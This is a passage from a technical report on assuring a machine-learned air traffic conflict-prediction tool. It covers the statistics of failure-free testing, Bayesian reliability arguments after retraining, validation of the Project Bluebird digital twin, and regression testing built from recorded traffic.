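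Multiplying four probabilities is correct only if each one holds *given that the earlier barriers have already failed*. The planned fix for the Type T makes this harder. It adds the transmitted descent rate as an input variable, and if the centre's short-term alert uses the same value, one faulty transmitter can defeat both. Suppose that half of the new version's remaining misses come from wrong transmitted values and that the alert always fails in those cases. The combined probability becomes

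$$0.5 \times 10^{-5} + 0.5 \times 10^{-4} = 5.5 \times 10^{-5},$$

and the tolerance drops to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The new version would have to miss less than a fifth as often as the original target allows, just to be as safe. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2019-04* (2019) includes a check for exactly this, that a new design neither harms the existing safety nets nor creates dependencies through which one cause can defeat several barriers.

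The 10⁻⁵ probability that a miss ends in an accident is too small to measure directly in practice. Showing with 95% confidence that it is that low would require about 300,000 misses without an accident. A tool that only just met its target across all European traffic would produce 194 misses a year, so collecting that many would take about 1,500 years. Engineers instead have to estimate each barrier's probability of failure separately and argue that the barriers fail for different reasons.

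Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed how badly such an argument can go wrong in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software in which several separately written versions of a program vote on each answer, but the mathematics is the same. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but they actually do so once in 10 million. A team could test for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. The system would be hundreds of times more dangerous than the team believed.

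Researchers have observed correlated failures in actual programs that failed often enough to measure. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. A controller and an alert program differ more than two programs written to one specification, so their failures may be less closely linked, but both use the same radar tracks.

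### What a failure-free test shows

Suppose the new version has a constant rate of $\lambda$ misses per flight hour. The chance that it gets through $T$ flight hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. If $\lambda$ is high, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that $\lambda$ is low. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

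For the tool's target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁵, $T$ is about 193,000 flight hours. If one miss occurs, the 3 becomes 4.74 and the test needs about 306,000 hours in total.

This test can easily reject a good version. A version whose true miss rate is half the target has a 78% chance of at least one miss in 193,000 hours, which is enough to fail. Even a version with a tenth of the target rate fails about one time in four. A centre that expects its new version to beat the target, but not by a factor of ten, should plan a longer test that allows a few misses.

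The test plan has to be chosen before testing starts. A version exactly at the limit passes the clean-run test 5% of the time, and if the engineers rerun it with fresh random traffic after each failure, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Someone who sees only the successful run can't tell that earlier runs failed, so the safety case should list every run.

In real traffic, 193,000 flight hours is a large but achievable amount. The busy sector with 15 aircraft at all times would supply them in about 18 months, and ten such sectors would in under two months. Showing that the European accident figure of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ is met would take 193 million hours, which is more than 15 years of all the flying in Europe. For this hazard's 1% share of that figure, it would take 19.3 billion hours.

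### Faster computers and the 1993 argument

Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish such low rates by testing. They considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission, or about once in 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take 1.1 million years to appear on average if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 were. They wrote that such systems were so expensive that a test could rarely use more than 10 copies.

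Running many copies of a simulator is now cheap. In fast-time simulation, one machine could plausibly run a sector with 15 aircraft at 50 times real time, so 1,000 machines could produce 750,000 simulated flight hours every hour.

| What the centre wants to bound | Rate per flight hour | Failure-free flight hours | All European traffic | 1,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses by the tool | 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 193,000 | 6 days | 15 minutes |
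| Misses, if controllers rely on it | 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.93 million | 8 weeks | 2.6 hours |
| Serious incidents from this hazard | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 19.3 million | 18 months | 26 hours |
| Accidents, all of air traffic management | 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ | 193 million | 15 years | 11 days |
| Accidents from this hazard | 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 19.3 billion | 1,500 years | 3 years |

A national air traffic organisation could readily manage eleven days of computing. The last row needs more machines but is also feasible. Butler and Finelli considered accelerated testing and accepted that it could work for a system that receives inputs slowly and that engineers can test quickly. They set it aside because real-time systems tend to use all the computing power they have, so they can't run much faster than real time, and because somebody has to decide whether each answer was right. Neither is a great obstacle for a conflict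 tool, because its input arrives only every few seconds and the simulator can determine whether a warning was due by letting the aircraft fly on with no one intervening.

The lower rows of the table, however, have a problem that more machines won't solve. To count accidents, the simulation must include the controllers, the pilots and TCAS as well as the tool, and at 50 times real time the people have to be models. The resulting bound on the accident rate therefore assumes that real controllers behave like their models.

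Butler and Finelli called failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliable" and rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ "moderate", and thought testing could verify only moderate or higher rates. They saw two options, both unappealing: relax the requirement to a moderate rate, or give up on proving by experiment that it is met. Air traffic control has in effect taken the first. The tool's target is moderate because the other barriers are counted on to reduce the risk by a factor of 100,000, and testing can't confirm that factor.

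Littlewood similarly found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, but another part acknowledges that showing extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

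### Situations the simulator cannot produce

A simulator produces only the situations that somebody built into it or that follow from what they built. Let $q$ be the share of real flight hours that lie outside these. The real failure rate is then

$$\lambda_{\text{real}} = (1-q)\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + q\,\lambda_{\text{out}},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in situations the simulator can produce and $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ the rate in the others. Simulated hours push the upper limit on $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ down towards zero. They provide no information at all about $\lambda_{\text{out}}$.

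Suppose one flight hour in a million falls outside the simulated conditions, so $q = 10^{-6}$, and the system fails once every ten hours in those conditions, so $\lambda_{\text{out}} = 0.1$. The second term, $q\lambda_{\text{out}}$, is then 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If the failures are accidents, this term alone is more than six times the European maximum, and a perfect result from 193 million simulated hours, or even 193 billion, would not reduce it.

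The same 10⁻⁷ hardly matters for the tool's own target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁵, because it is less than 1% of it. With $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ still at 0.1, the second term reaches the tool's whole target when $q$ is 1.55 × 10⁻⁴, or one flight hour in about 6,500. It reaches the European accident figure when $q$ is 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, or about two flight hours a year in all of Europe. Nobody can seriously claim to have a simulator complete enough to meet the European figure, but one that leaves out less than an hour in 6,500 is at least conceivable.

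The engineers in the Type T example test the new version with the transmitted descent rate correct, wrong and missing. But the simulator includes only the kinds of wrong rate they thought of, perhaps a constant error or a frozen value. Their tests would miss an aircraft that transmits a correct rate 20 seconds late. They might also miss a day when an airspace closure next door sends unfamiliar traffic through the sector on routes new to the model.

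Recorded traffic can put an upper limit on $q$. If the engineers check $N$ representative flight hours and find nothing that the simulator could not have produced, the same arithmetic as before gives $q < 3/N$ with 95% confidence. About 19,300 hours would bring $q$ below 1.55 × 10⁻⁴, and one busy sector produces those in eight weeks. The accident figure would take 19.3 million hours, so the engineers would again need the real flight hours that simulation was meant to replace. The check also works only if a person or program can recognise situations that the simulator's builders never imagined, and a 20-second delay, for example, is easy to mistake for a slow pilot.

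For this reason, a long simulation without failures is much better evidence about the tool's misses than about accidents. EASA lists excluding rare circumstances as one source of uncertainty in a risk analysis, and asks providers to justify any exclusions in the safety case. An honest safety case for the conflict tool would state the limit on $q$, how the engineers obtained it, and the value of $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ they assumed.

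### Hours that repeat one another

The 3/T bound assumes that every flight hour is a new chance of failure. With software, it is easy to break that assumption without noticing. Butler and Finelli point out that a program doesn't wear out, so it is either right or wrong for a given input, and all the randomness comes from the inputs. Running the same traffic through the same version twice therefore adds hours to the total without adding evidence.

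Slight variations on the same traffic add some evidence, but much less than their number suggests. Suppose the engineers build 193,000 flight hours by varying the flights in 100 recorded days. They change departure times and descent rates, but every variant of a day keeps that day's wind, military activity and sector layout. Now suppose that the tool goes wrong in a particular strong wind at high altitude that occurs on one day in 200. The chance that none of the 100 recorded days has it is

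$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61.$$

There is a 61% chance that the condition never occurs in the test, and running ten times as many variants of the same days would not change that. For faults of this kind, the sample size is 100 days, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad days is about 3%.

Counting each prediction as a separate trial has a similar problem. With a radar update every four seconds, the tool makes 60 predictions about a conflict that builds up over four minutes. Most of them will be right or wrong together, depending on whether the tool has the right descent rate, so they amount to one trial.

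Flight hours are a crude measure of testing, because an aircraft alone in a sector doesn't test conflict warnings. If a pair of aircraft needs a warning once every 20 flight hours, 193,000 hours contain about 9,700 conflicts. The target then allows one missed warning in about 3,200 conflicts, which is demanding for a learned model. Counting conflicts instead of hours also lets the engineers fill the simulation with conflicts and leave out the empty hours, as long as they know how often each kind of conflict occurs in real traffic.

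### Adding what the engineers already believe

Besides a clean test, engineers usually have other evidence, such as how they built the tool, what reviews it went through and how similar tools have behaved. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how much this evidence can help, using Bayesian statistics, a method for updating a prior belief with new evidence.

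If the engineers start with almost no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely, the chance that a version with $t$ failure-free hours behind it survives another $x$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+x}.$$

After 193,000 clean hours, then, there is an even chance of another 193,000, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next 193 million will be clean. A short test can leave someone confident of an extremely low rate only if they were nearly that confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini thought that the usual sources of such confidence, good development practice and past experience, were too weak to provide it.

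The Bayesian method is difficult to apply because it requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has such detailed beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed, only requires the engineers to commit to one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is no more than a tenth of the target". The analyst then considers every complete set of beliefs that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

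It is possible to work out what that is. Call the target $p$, the low rate $\varepsilon$ and the initial confidence $\theta$. The gloomiest case puts all of the good 90% at exactly $\varepsilon$, the worst rate that the statement allows for it. It puts the other 10% just above $p$, where a version is too dangerous but as hard as possible to catch. After $T$ hours without a failure, the confidence that the version meets its target is at least

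$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)e^{-pT}}.$$

A team that starts out 90% confident that the tool meets its target needs about 54,000 hours of testing to reach 95% confidence, little more than a quarter of the 193,000 hours given by the simple bound. A team that starts at 50% needs 211,000 hours, and one that starts at 10% needs 369,000. Good earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but a team with real doubts should test for longer than the simple bound requires.

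The method improves on both an invented prior and no prior, but it can't establish whether the 90% is justified. For conventional software, engineers might base that figure on code review and the record of a development process. A learned model has no readable rules for a reviewer to check, and the engineers in the example have just learned they were wrong about its predecessor, so they would find 90% hard to defend. The method also counts the test hours at face value, so it doesn't address $\lambda_{\text{out}}$.

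### Why a retrained model doesn't inherit its record

Suppose the old version had run for years with few known misses. It is tempting to credit the new one with those years, since it is the same tool with one fault repaired. In terms of rates,

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda_{\text{removed}} + \lambda_{\text{added}}.$$

The old record limits the first term but contains nothing about the last, because the faults that retraining introduces did not exist when the record was made. In conventional software, an engineer who alters ten lines can often argue that the change can't have affected most of the program. Retraining refits the whole model, so engineers can't make that argument here.

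An older approach, the reliability growth model, fits a curve to the failure rate as engineers remove one fault after another, and uses it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied such models to published data for six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one fault removed to 0.0008 with six removed. According to the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Even for a slower system that could be tested at 1,000 times normal speed, finding the last fault would take 42 years. These curves also describe programs that improve steadily, which retraining does not guarantee.

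In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020), Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Strigini and Xingyu Zhao used conservative Bayesian methods to combine the old system's record with an assessor's confidence that the new system is an improvement. The simplest version of such an argument adds up the doubts. If the centre is 95% sure that the old version met the target and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, it can be only 85% sure that the new one meets the target in the worst case, where the two doubts never overlap.

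Their more surprising result is that we can't justify using beliefs about the old version as the starting point for testing the new one, even if we are certain the new one is better. Although this approach looks cautious, it can make the new version seem safer than it is.

Suppose, for example, that the old version was either good, with one miss in a million hours, or bad, with one in 10,000, and the engineers think the two equally likely. Their repair changes nothing if the version was good, but improves the rate to one miss in 50,000 hours if it was bad. The new version is never worse than the old one, but if the old one was bad, the new one still falls short of the target of one miss in 64,500 hours. The new version then completes 50,000 hours without a miss.

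After a clean run, the engineers should be 72% sure that the new version is good. A bad version that has been partly repaired has a chance of $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of a clean run, because the repair made the remaining fault rarer and so harder for the test to find. If the engineers instead start from their beliefs about the old version, they put that chance at only $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and end up 99% sure that the new version is good.

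The Type T fix could easily follow this pattern. The old model was wrong about every fast descent, which any decent test would expose. The retrained model may be wrong only when the transmitted rate is late or missing. It is probably safer, but a short test is much more likely to miss its errors.

Some evidence carries over after retraining. Engineers can still run all the recorded traffic through the new version. Where both versions give the same output, experience with the old one still counts for something, so the engineers can concentrate on the situations where the outputs differ. But the hours on the new version start from zero with each retraining, so a centre that retrains every six months can't rely on a trial that needs 18 months of one sector's traffic. It has to spread the trial over more sectors, simulate more, or retrain less often.

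The barrier figure of 10⁻⁵ also needs reassessing. In guidance proposed in 2019, EASA noted that a safety assessment valid in one operating context may not be valid in another. The controllers are part of that context. Those who worked with the old version learned not to trust it on fast descents, so some will have caught conflicts it missed. If the new version is better, they will stop checking. The centre can watch for this by tracking from month to month how often controllers act on a conflict before the tool warns them.

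## Building a simulated airspace and checking it against the real one

The value of simulated flight hours depends on the quality of the simulator. In Project Bluebird, NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built a well-documented simulator of en-route traffic, a digital twin, to train and test air traffic control agents. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and how closely it matches real traffic. The simulator covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, which has 32 basic sectors and usually merges them into 5 to 15 larger ones, depending on demand.

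The hypothetical centre with the Type T problem would have to build its own twin, because the maps and the learned parts come from local data. The Bluebird team planned to release part of its software openly in April 2026. That could save another centre some programming, but the centre would still have to collect and clean its own recordings.

### Flights, clearances and weather

The London data cover more than 20 million flights since 2016. They include each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every six seconds, its flight plan, the clearances it received, and the agreements between sectors about where and at what level it would cross the boundary between them. The airspace map matches the date, so a replay of a day in 2019 uses that day's sector boundaries.

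Some of the recorded clearances are wrong. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, describe a common error: a controller tells a crew to descend when ready, but the system logs "descend now" by default. A simulated aircraft that followed the log would descend immediately, whereas the real one stayed level for a while first. Checking the radio transmissions would take far too long, so the team uses radar data to measure how long each crew waited and relabels the clearance accordingly.

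The twin keeps two versions of the weather. The agents can access a forecast, such as the UK Met Office's, which comes at three-hour intervals. They cannot access the "true" wind that moves the simulated aircraft. For past days, this wind comes from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction by the European weather centre that combines observations with a weather model. A test of a conflict-prediction tool needs the same separation, because a tool with access to the true wind has a perfect forecast and will do better in the simulator than it could in service.

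### The switch from replay to simulation

The twin combines replay with closed-loop simulation, because replay alone can't show what would have happened if the controller had not turned an aircraft. The user chooses one or more sectors to simulate, and aircraft everywhere else follow their recorded tracks. When control of an aircraft passes to a simulated sector, the twin stops following the recording and calculates the aircraft's movement from the instructions it receives. The aircraft remains simulated until it leaves the airspace. Traffic therefore reaches the tested sector at real times, levels and speeds, and in the awkward bunches that invented traffic can lack.

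Replaying recorded traffic in neighbouring sectors can cause problems when a flight leaves the simulated sector. Suppose an agent delivers a flight to the next sector two minutes later than the real controller did. The replayed aircraft there can't react, so the late flight may come too close to one of them. This loss of separation would be weak evidence of how well the agent performs. Testers should either count only events inside the simulated sector or simulate the neighbouring sectors too. The twin also lets people control the neighbouring sectors.

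A simple program simulates the pilot. It responds to each instruction after a realistic delay, and testers can set how often it misinterprets one. The simulated rate of accidents from misinterpreted instructions is therefore only as reliable as that setting. The twin does not yet support holding patterns or conditional clearances, which real controllers use, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

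### How a simulated aircraft descends

The twin's model of climbs and descents starts from EUROCONTROL's BADA, which calculates the rate of climb or descent from an energy balance:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{(T - D)\,V}{m g}\, f$$

Here $h$ is altitude, $T$ thrust, $D$ drag, $V$ airspeed, $m$ mass and $g$ gravity, and $f$ is the share of the energy that goes into changing altitude instead of speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust, so the result is negative. BADA uses standard values for each aircraft type, so every simulated Boeing 737-800 that starts down from the same level under the same conditions follows the same path, although the paths of real ones vary a great deal.

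Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025), in *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, keep the equation but replace the standard drag and speed with values learned from 116,066 recorded descents by 13 aircraft types. Aircraft transmit their speed and rate of descent, so the researchers can solve the equation backwards for the drag that would explain each recorded descent. They then write drag as an average curve plus a weighted sum of a few standard curves,

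$$D(h) = \mu_D(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(h),$$

and do the same for speed. Each real flight has its own set of weights $\alpha_i$. The researchers fit a probability distribution to these sets, one aircraft type at a time. To create a new aircraft, the twin draws a set of weights at random and solves the BADA equation with the resulting drag and speed. On a laptop, generating a descent takes about five milliseconds.

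The training data include only free descents, without the level-offs and speed or rate restrictions that controllers impose, so interrupted descents don't distort the learned rate. But the researchers also removed every radar return with a descent rate below 500 feet a minute, which cuts out the start of each descent, when the rate is still increasing.

The twin runs at about 10 times real time for the whole London area, 50 times for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios. One copy can therefore simulate a day of the whole area in about two and a half hours, or a year of one sector in about a week.

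### The comparison with real flights

Pepper and colleagues tested the trajectory model on recorded traffic from the week starting 1 July 2019. They gave the twin the real positions, clearances and routes, and ran it with the average drag and speed curves instead of random draws. They then repeated the run with BADA and compared both with what the aircraft did. The table shows the mean absolute errors for the Boeing 737-800, the most common type in this airspace, during descent, the hardest phase of flight to model.

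| Quantity | Digital twin | BADA | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots | 27% |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet a minute | 1,009 feet a minute | 44% |

The twin is better than BADA, but its average error of 566 feet a minute is still large, given that an error of 800 caused the Type T event. Most of the 566 probably comes from differences between flights, which no single prediction can capture. In Hodgkin and colleagues' tests of the simplest version of their model, the *average* simulated 737-800 was within 30 feet a minute of the average real one at a reference altitude.

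The test week also falls within July to September 2019, the three months the training flights came from, and neither Pepper and colleagues nor Keane and colleagues say that they kept it out of training. Any overlap probably helped the twin only slightly, since an average over tens of thousands of flights hardly depends on any one of them. Still, the test doesn't show how well the twin would match winter traffic or the way airlines fly in 2026.

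To check the random draws, the team compared how long simulated and real 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent, using real flights held back from training. Let $F_{\text{real}}(t)$ be the share of real descents that take at most $t$ seconds, and $F_{\text{sim}}(t)$ the same share for simulated ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two,

$$\max_t \left|F_{\text{real}}(t) - F_{\text{sim}}(t)\right| = 0.158,$$

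so at the worst point the shares differ by 15.8 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves, 31.8 seconds. It is the average amount by which someone would have to shift the simulated times to turn their distribution into the real one.

Whether 31.8 seconds is good enough depends on the tool under test. An error of that size hardly matters for a flow forecast that counts the aircraft in a sector each hour. But an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute covers 1,060 feet in that time, which is more than the vertical separation minimum. A fidelity figure is therefore of little use unless readers know what was compared and how much error was allowed. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) quotes the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration as saying that three digital twins built for the agency's SMART flow-planning system represent the airspace "at about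 a 96% confidence level". His remark doesn't specify the quantity compared or the error allowed.

The twin also reproduces 31 practice exercises from the NATS training college, whose course the agents' graded examinations are based on. Trainees had run each exercise 32 times on the college's simulator. The team started the twin from the logs of those runs, issued the same clearances at the same moments and measured the difference in aircraft positions every six seconds. College instructors suggested that errors below 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average errors for all 31 exercises were well below both thresholds.

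This shows that the twin copies the college simulator well, but not that it matches real aircraft, because for these exercises the twin uses a separate trajectory program tuned to match the college's. The averages can also hide a serious error. In an exercise with 20 aircraft, one could be 10 miles out of place throughout and add only half a mile to the average. Keane and colleagues propose looking at the largest error along each trajectory, which would reveal the problem.

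### Why the averages say little about the tails

Dangerous flights tend to be unusual, and unusual flights have little effect on the published distances between simulated and real descents. With a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.158, descents as slow as the slowest 1% of real ones could make up anywhere from none to nearly 17% of the simulated ones. The Wasserstein distance isn't much more sensitive to rare flights. If one real descent in 1,000 takes five minutes longer than any the simulator produces, that adds only 0.3 seconds to the distance.

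The model also keeps only enough standard curves to explain 80% of the variation in the training data. It discards any draw whose drag or speed is below 95% of the lowest value, or above 105% of the highest, in the training flights at that altitude. These limits are sensible because the model would otherwise sometimes produce aircraft that can't exist, but they also prevent it from producing flights much more extreme than those in the one summer of training data.

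Hodgkin and colleagues found that the simulated flights lacked some real behaviour. Several real 737-800s began their descent slowly, at a nearly constant rate, and only later descended like the others. Many real Dash 8 turboprops switched from one steady rate to a steeper one, while the simulated ones followed a smooth curve. A conflict tool that projects the current rate forward would predict the wrong altitude after a sudden change of rate, so a simulator that omits such changes makes the test too easy.

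The problem is worse for rare aircraft types. The data included 41,011 descents by 737-800s but only 257 by Beechcraft King Airs, and the researchers set aside a fifth of each for testing. As with a failure-free test, if a behaviour appears in none of the $N$ test flights, its true share could still be as high as about $3/N$. This limit is about 1 flight in 2,700 for the 737-800 and 1 in 17 for the King Air.

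Unusual flights also tend to occur together. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026), in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, point out that earlier versions of the model drew each aircraft's performance without regard to the weather or the airline. Accounting for such factors improved the simulated climbs by 20% across six measures. Suppose one Type T in ten descends fast. If the simulator draws each flight independently, two in succession will both be fast in about one pair in 100. But if all the fast ones belong to one airline whose flights arrive together, the real figure is closer to one in ten, and a controller will face two bad predictions at once far more often than in the simulator.

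Some events, such as radio failures, aircraft straying into controlled airspace and cabin decompressions, occur in the twin only if somebody sets them up by hand. Pepper and colleagues leave generating them automatically to future work. They also try to exclude emergency, military and police flights from their data. All of these events and flights belong to the out-of-simulator term $q\lambda_{\text{out}}$, which longer runs can't reduce.

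### When the simulator and the tool learn from the same data

Suppose the invented centre trains its simulator on the same recordings as its conflict tool, and both have learned from interrupted descents that a Type T descends at 1,200 feet a minute. The simulated aircraft will then behave exactly as the old version of the tool predicts. That version will pass every test, and the simulator will never reproduce the incident that prompted the change.

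The simulator and the tool can share other errors too. If the log records "descend now" when the controller said "when ready", both may model crews as slower to respond than they are. If both are built on BADA, they may share its standard aircraft weights. The separately written programs that failed on the same inputs had a similar problem, but here the simulator is supposed to test the tool. No published study appears to have measured how much such shared errors inflate the test results of learned air traffic control tools.

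Training the two on different flights helps only partly, because flights from the same archive were recorded by the same radars and logging software. A second simulator built by another method gives better protection but is expensive. Controllers can catch visible faults. Marc Thomas, who leads the twin's development at NATS, told Karp and Iannotta of *Aerospace America* that controllers sometimes object that an aircraft would not have entered at a certain place or that a sector is the wrong shape. But even an experienced controller is unlikely to notice that only 1% of simulated flights are descending fast when 3% should be.

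### The argument for the twin's fidelity

Keane and colleagues organise their evidence as an assurance case, which has the same form as a safety case but can be used to argue for any property. Its top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Six definitions fix the meaning of terms such as "sufficient accuracy" and "intended uses". The supporting argument has 11 main claims divided into four parts, and each part relies on the ones before it.

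| Part of the argument | What the team checks | An error that belongs here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Recordings against the real world | The log says "descend now" instead of "when ready" |
| Virtual airspace | Replay against the recordings | A minimum speed becomes an exact speed |
| Trajectory prediction | Simulated flights against the replay | A slow start to a descent disappears |
| Use by agents | The connection, and the means of judging an agent | A message arrives late or twice |

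This division makes errors easier to trace. If a simulated flight is in the wrong place but its replay is right, the error is in the trajectory prediction.

Each main claim splits into narrower ones. One is that the random draws reproduce the real distributions for descending 737-800s, supported by the distances for speed, rate of descent and descent time. The team also writes down its assumptions and gives a reason for each. One is that these distances have no fixed threshold for failure, because BADA makes only a single prediction and so can't serve as a benchmark for a whole distribution. For now, the team checks whether the distributions look similar and whether its own model is improving.

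That is honest, but a check can't fail if it has no threshold. Another part of the same argument does have one. The twin can use a large language model to create traffic scenarios from a written request, and the team requires a score of 100% on its benchmarks for requests in which no aircraft conflict. GPT-5 achieved this once it received feedback on its mistakes. Keane and colleagues do not yet say that the twin as a whole has met its top claim.

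The argument leaves out safety. It covers whether the twin can count an agent's losses of separation, but not whether the agent will avoid them. The project has a separate assurance case for an agent, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, but its goal is explainability. Keane and colleagues also assume that the twin and the agents can have separate assurance cases, though they acknowledge that the combination may behave in ways that neither case covers. For operational use, they would want stricter thresholds, a search for failure modes, and measures of the bad end of a distribution instead of its mean.

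The claim also covers only the stated uses, which are training and testing agents. NATS has since used the twin to help select trainee controllers, a task that probably requires less realism. Testing a conflict-prediction tool would be another new use and would need its own evidence.

### The check that the Type T fix needs

Before the invented centre uses its simulator to test the descent-rate fix, it must check that simulated Type T descent rates match real ones. At each altitude, the average rate and the fast and slow ends of the range must all match. The comparison must use real flights that neither the simulator nor the tool was trained on.

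The published distances for the 737-800 would be too large, and a miss rate calculated from a simulator with those distances would be almost meaningless. For rate of descent, Keane and colleagues report Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances of 0.145 above and 0.149 below the altitude at which crews switch from holding a Mach number to holding an airspeed. If 30% of real Type T descents are in the dangerous range of about 1,560 to 2,570 feet a minute, a distance of 0.145 allows the simulated share to be anything from 1% to 59%, because the cumulative distribution can be off by up to 14.5 percentage points at each end of the range.

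The centre could hold back a fifth of a year's 7,300 Type T descents, or 1,460. The engineers would sort these into bands by rate of descent and compare the real and simulated shares in each band. With 100 real flights in a band, they would know the real share to within about 20%, so they could reasonably require the simulated share to be within a third of it. With 10 flights, they would know it only to within about 60%. For those rare rates, the engineers should set the descent rate by hand, check whether the tool warns in time, and assume that such flights are as common as they could be given the data.

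The fix also uses the transmitted rate, so the simulator has to produce that value separately from the aircraft's true motion. The engineers can measure its delays, gaps and errors by comparing recorded transmissions with the actual change in altitude between radar updates. They also need to check the start of the descent, which Hodgkin and colleagues' method removes. In the Type T event, the tool has 90 seconds from the start of the descent to give its two-minute warning. If a real Type T takes 30 seconds to reach its full descent rate and the simulated one reaches it at once, the tool gets the right input up to 30 seconds too early in the simulation.

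Finally, the engineers should run the old version in the simulator and compare its errors in predicted altitude with those it made on the held-back flights. If the old version predicts Type T descents well in the simulator, they have to fix the simulator before testing the new version.

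## Long simulation runs and comparison with the old version

Once the simulator reproduces the old version's errors, the centre can start testing the new version. The quickest tests should come first, because after a failure at any stage the engineers have to return to the design and repeat everything. If each of the 7,560 variations on the Type T event lasts ten simulated minutes, one machine running at 50 times real time can finish them in about 25 hours. Tests with controllers come later, partly because a single real-time exercise may take months to plan, prepare, run and report on, according to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022).

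| Run | What goes in | What the engineers measure | What stops the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident scenarios | The original event and its variations | Time from warning to loss of separation, unnecessary warnings | A late warning in the original event or in the range the fix should cover |
| Regression set | A fixed library of recorded encounters, the same for every version | Encounters that the new version fixes and encounters that it breaks | A new miss that nobody can explain |
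| Months of replay | Every recorded message in its original order | Disagreements between the versions, memory use, response time | A crash, a gap in the output, or memory use that keeps rising |
| Closed-loop fast-time simulation | Real arrivals into the sector, simulated aircraft, a simulated controller | Misses per flight hour, losses of separation, instructions per flight | More misses than the test plan allows |

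The team should write down the stopping rules before the first run. ICAO's *ATMAS Implementation and Operations Guidance Document Edition 1.5* (2025), which covers new air traffic systems in the Asia-Pacific region, recommends a process for stopping, diagnosing, continuing or resetting a stability test when a problem appears. People will be tempted to bend the rule on resetting the test. If the engineers repair a fault on day 20 of a 30-day run and carry on, the repaired version will have been tested for only ten days.

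### Making conflicts out of recorded traffic

Regression testing reruns old tests on new software to find what the change has broken. For a conflict tool, the test set needs conflicts, but recordings contain hardly any because controllers prevented them. Paglione, Oaks and Ryan, in *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe*, describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) creates conflicts by shifting whole flights in time. If two aircraft crossed the same point 12 minutes apart, delaying the first by 12 minutes makes them meet there. The tracks still contain real radar errors, and neither aircraft turns away from the other, because no controller had a reason to turn it. Julião (2022) treats this technique as a way to correct the bias that controllers' interventions introduce into recorded data. Oaks et al. (2003) compare three ways of choosing the shifts,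 including compressing the timeline and adjusting flights at random.

A typical FAA scenario lasts several hours and contains 1,500 to 3,000 flights and more than 100 conflicts. The mix of conflicts strongly affects the score. A head-on conflict between two level aircraft is easy to predict. A conflict is much harder to predict when a climbing aircraft and a descending one on nearly the same heading come just inside the minimum separation. A miss rate is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which scenarios produced it, and the old and new versions must run on the same scenarios.

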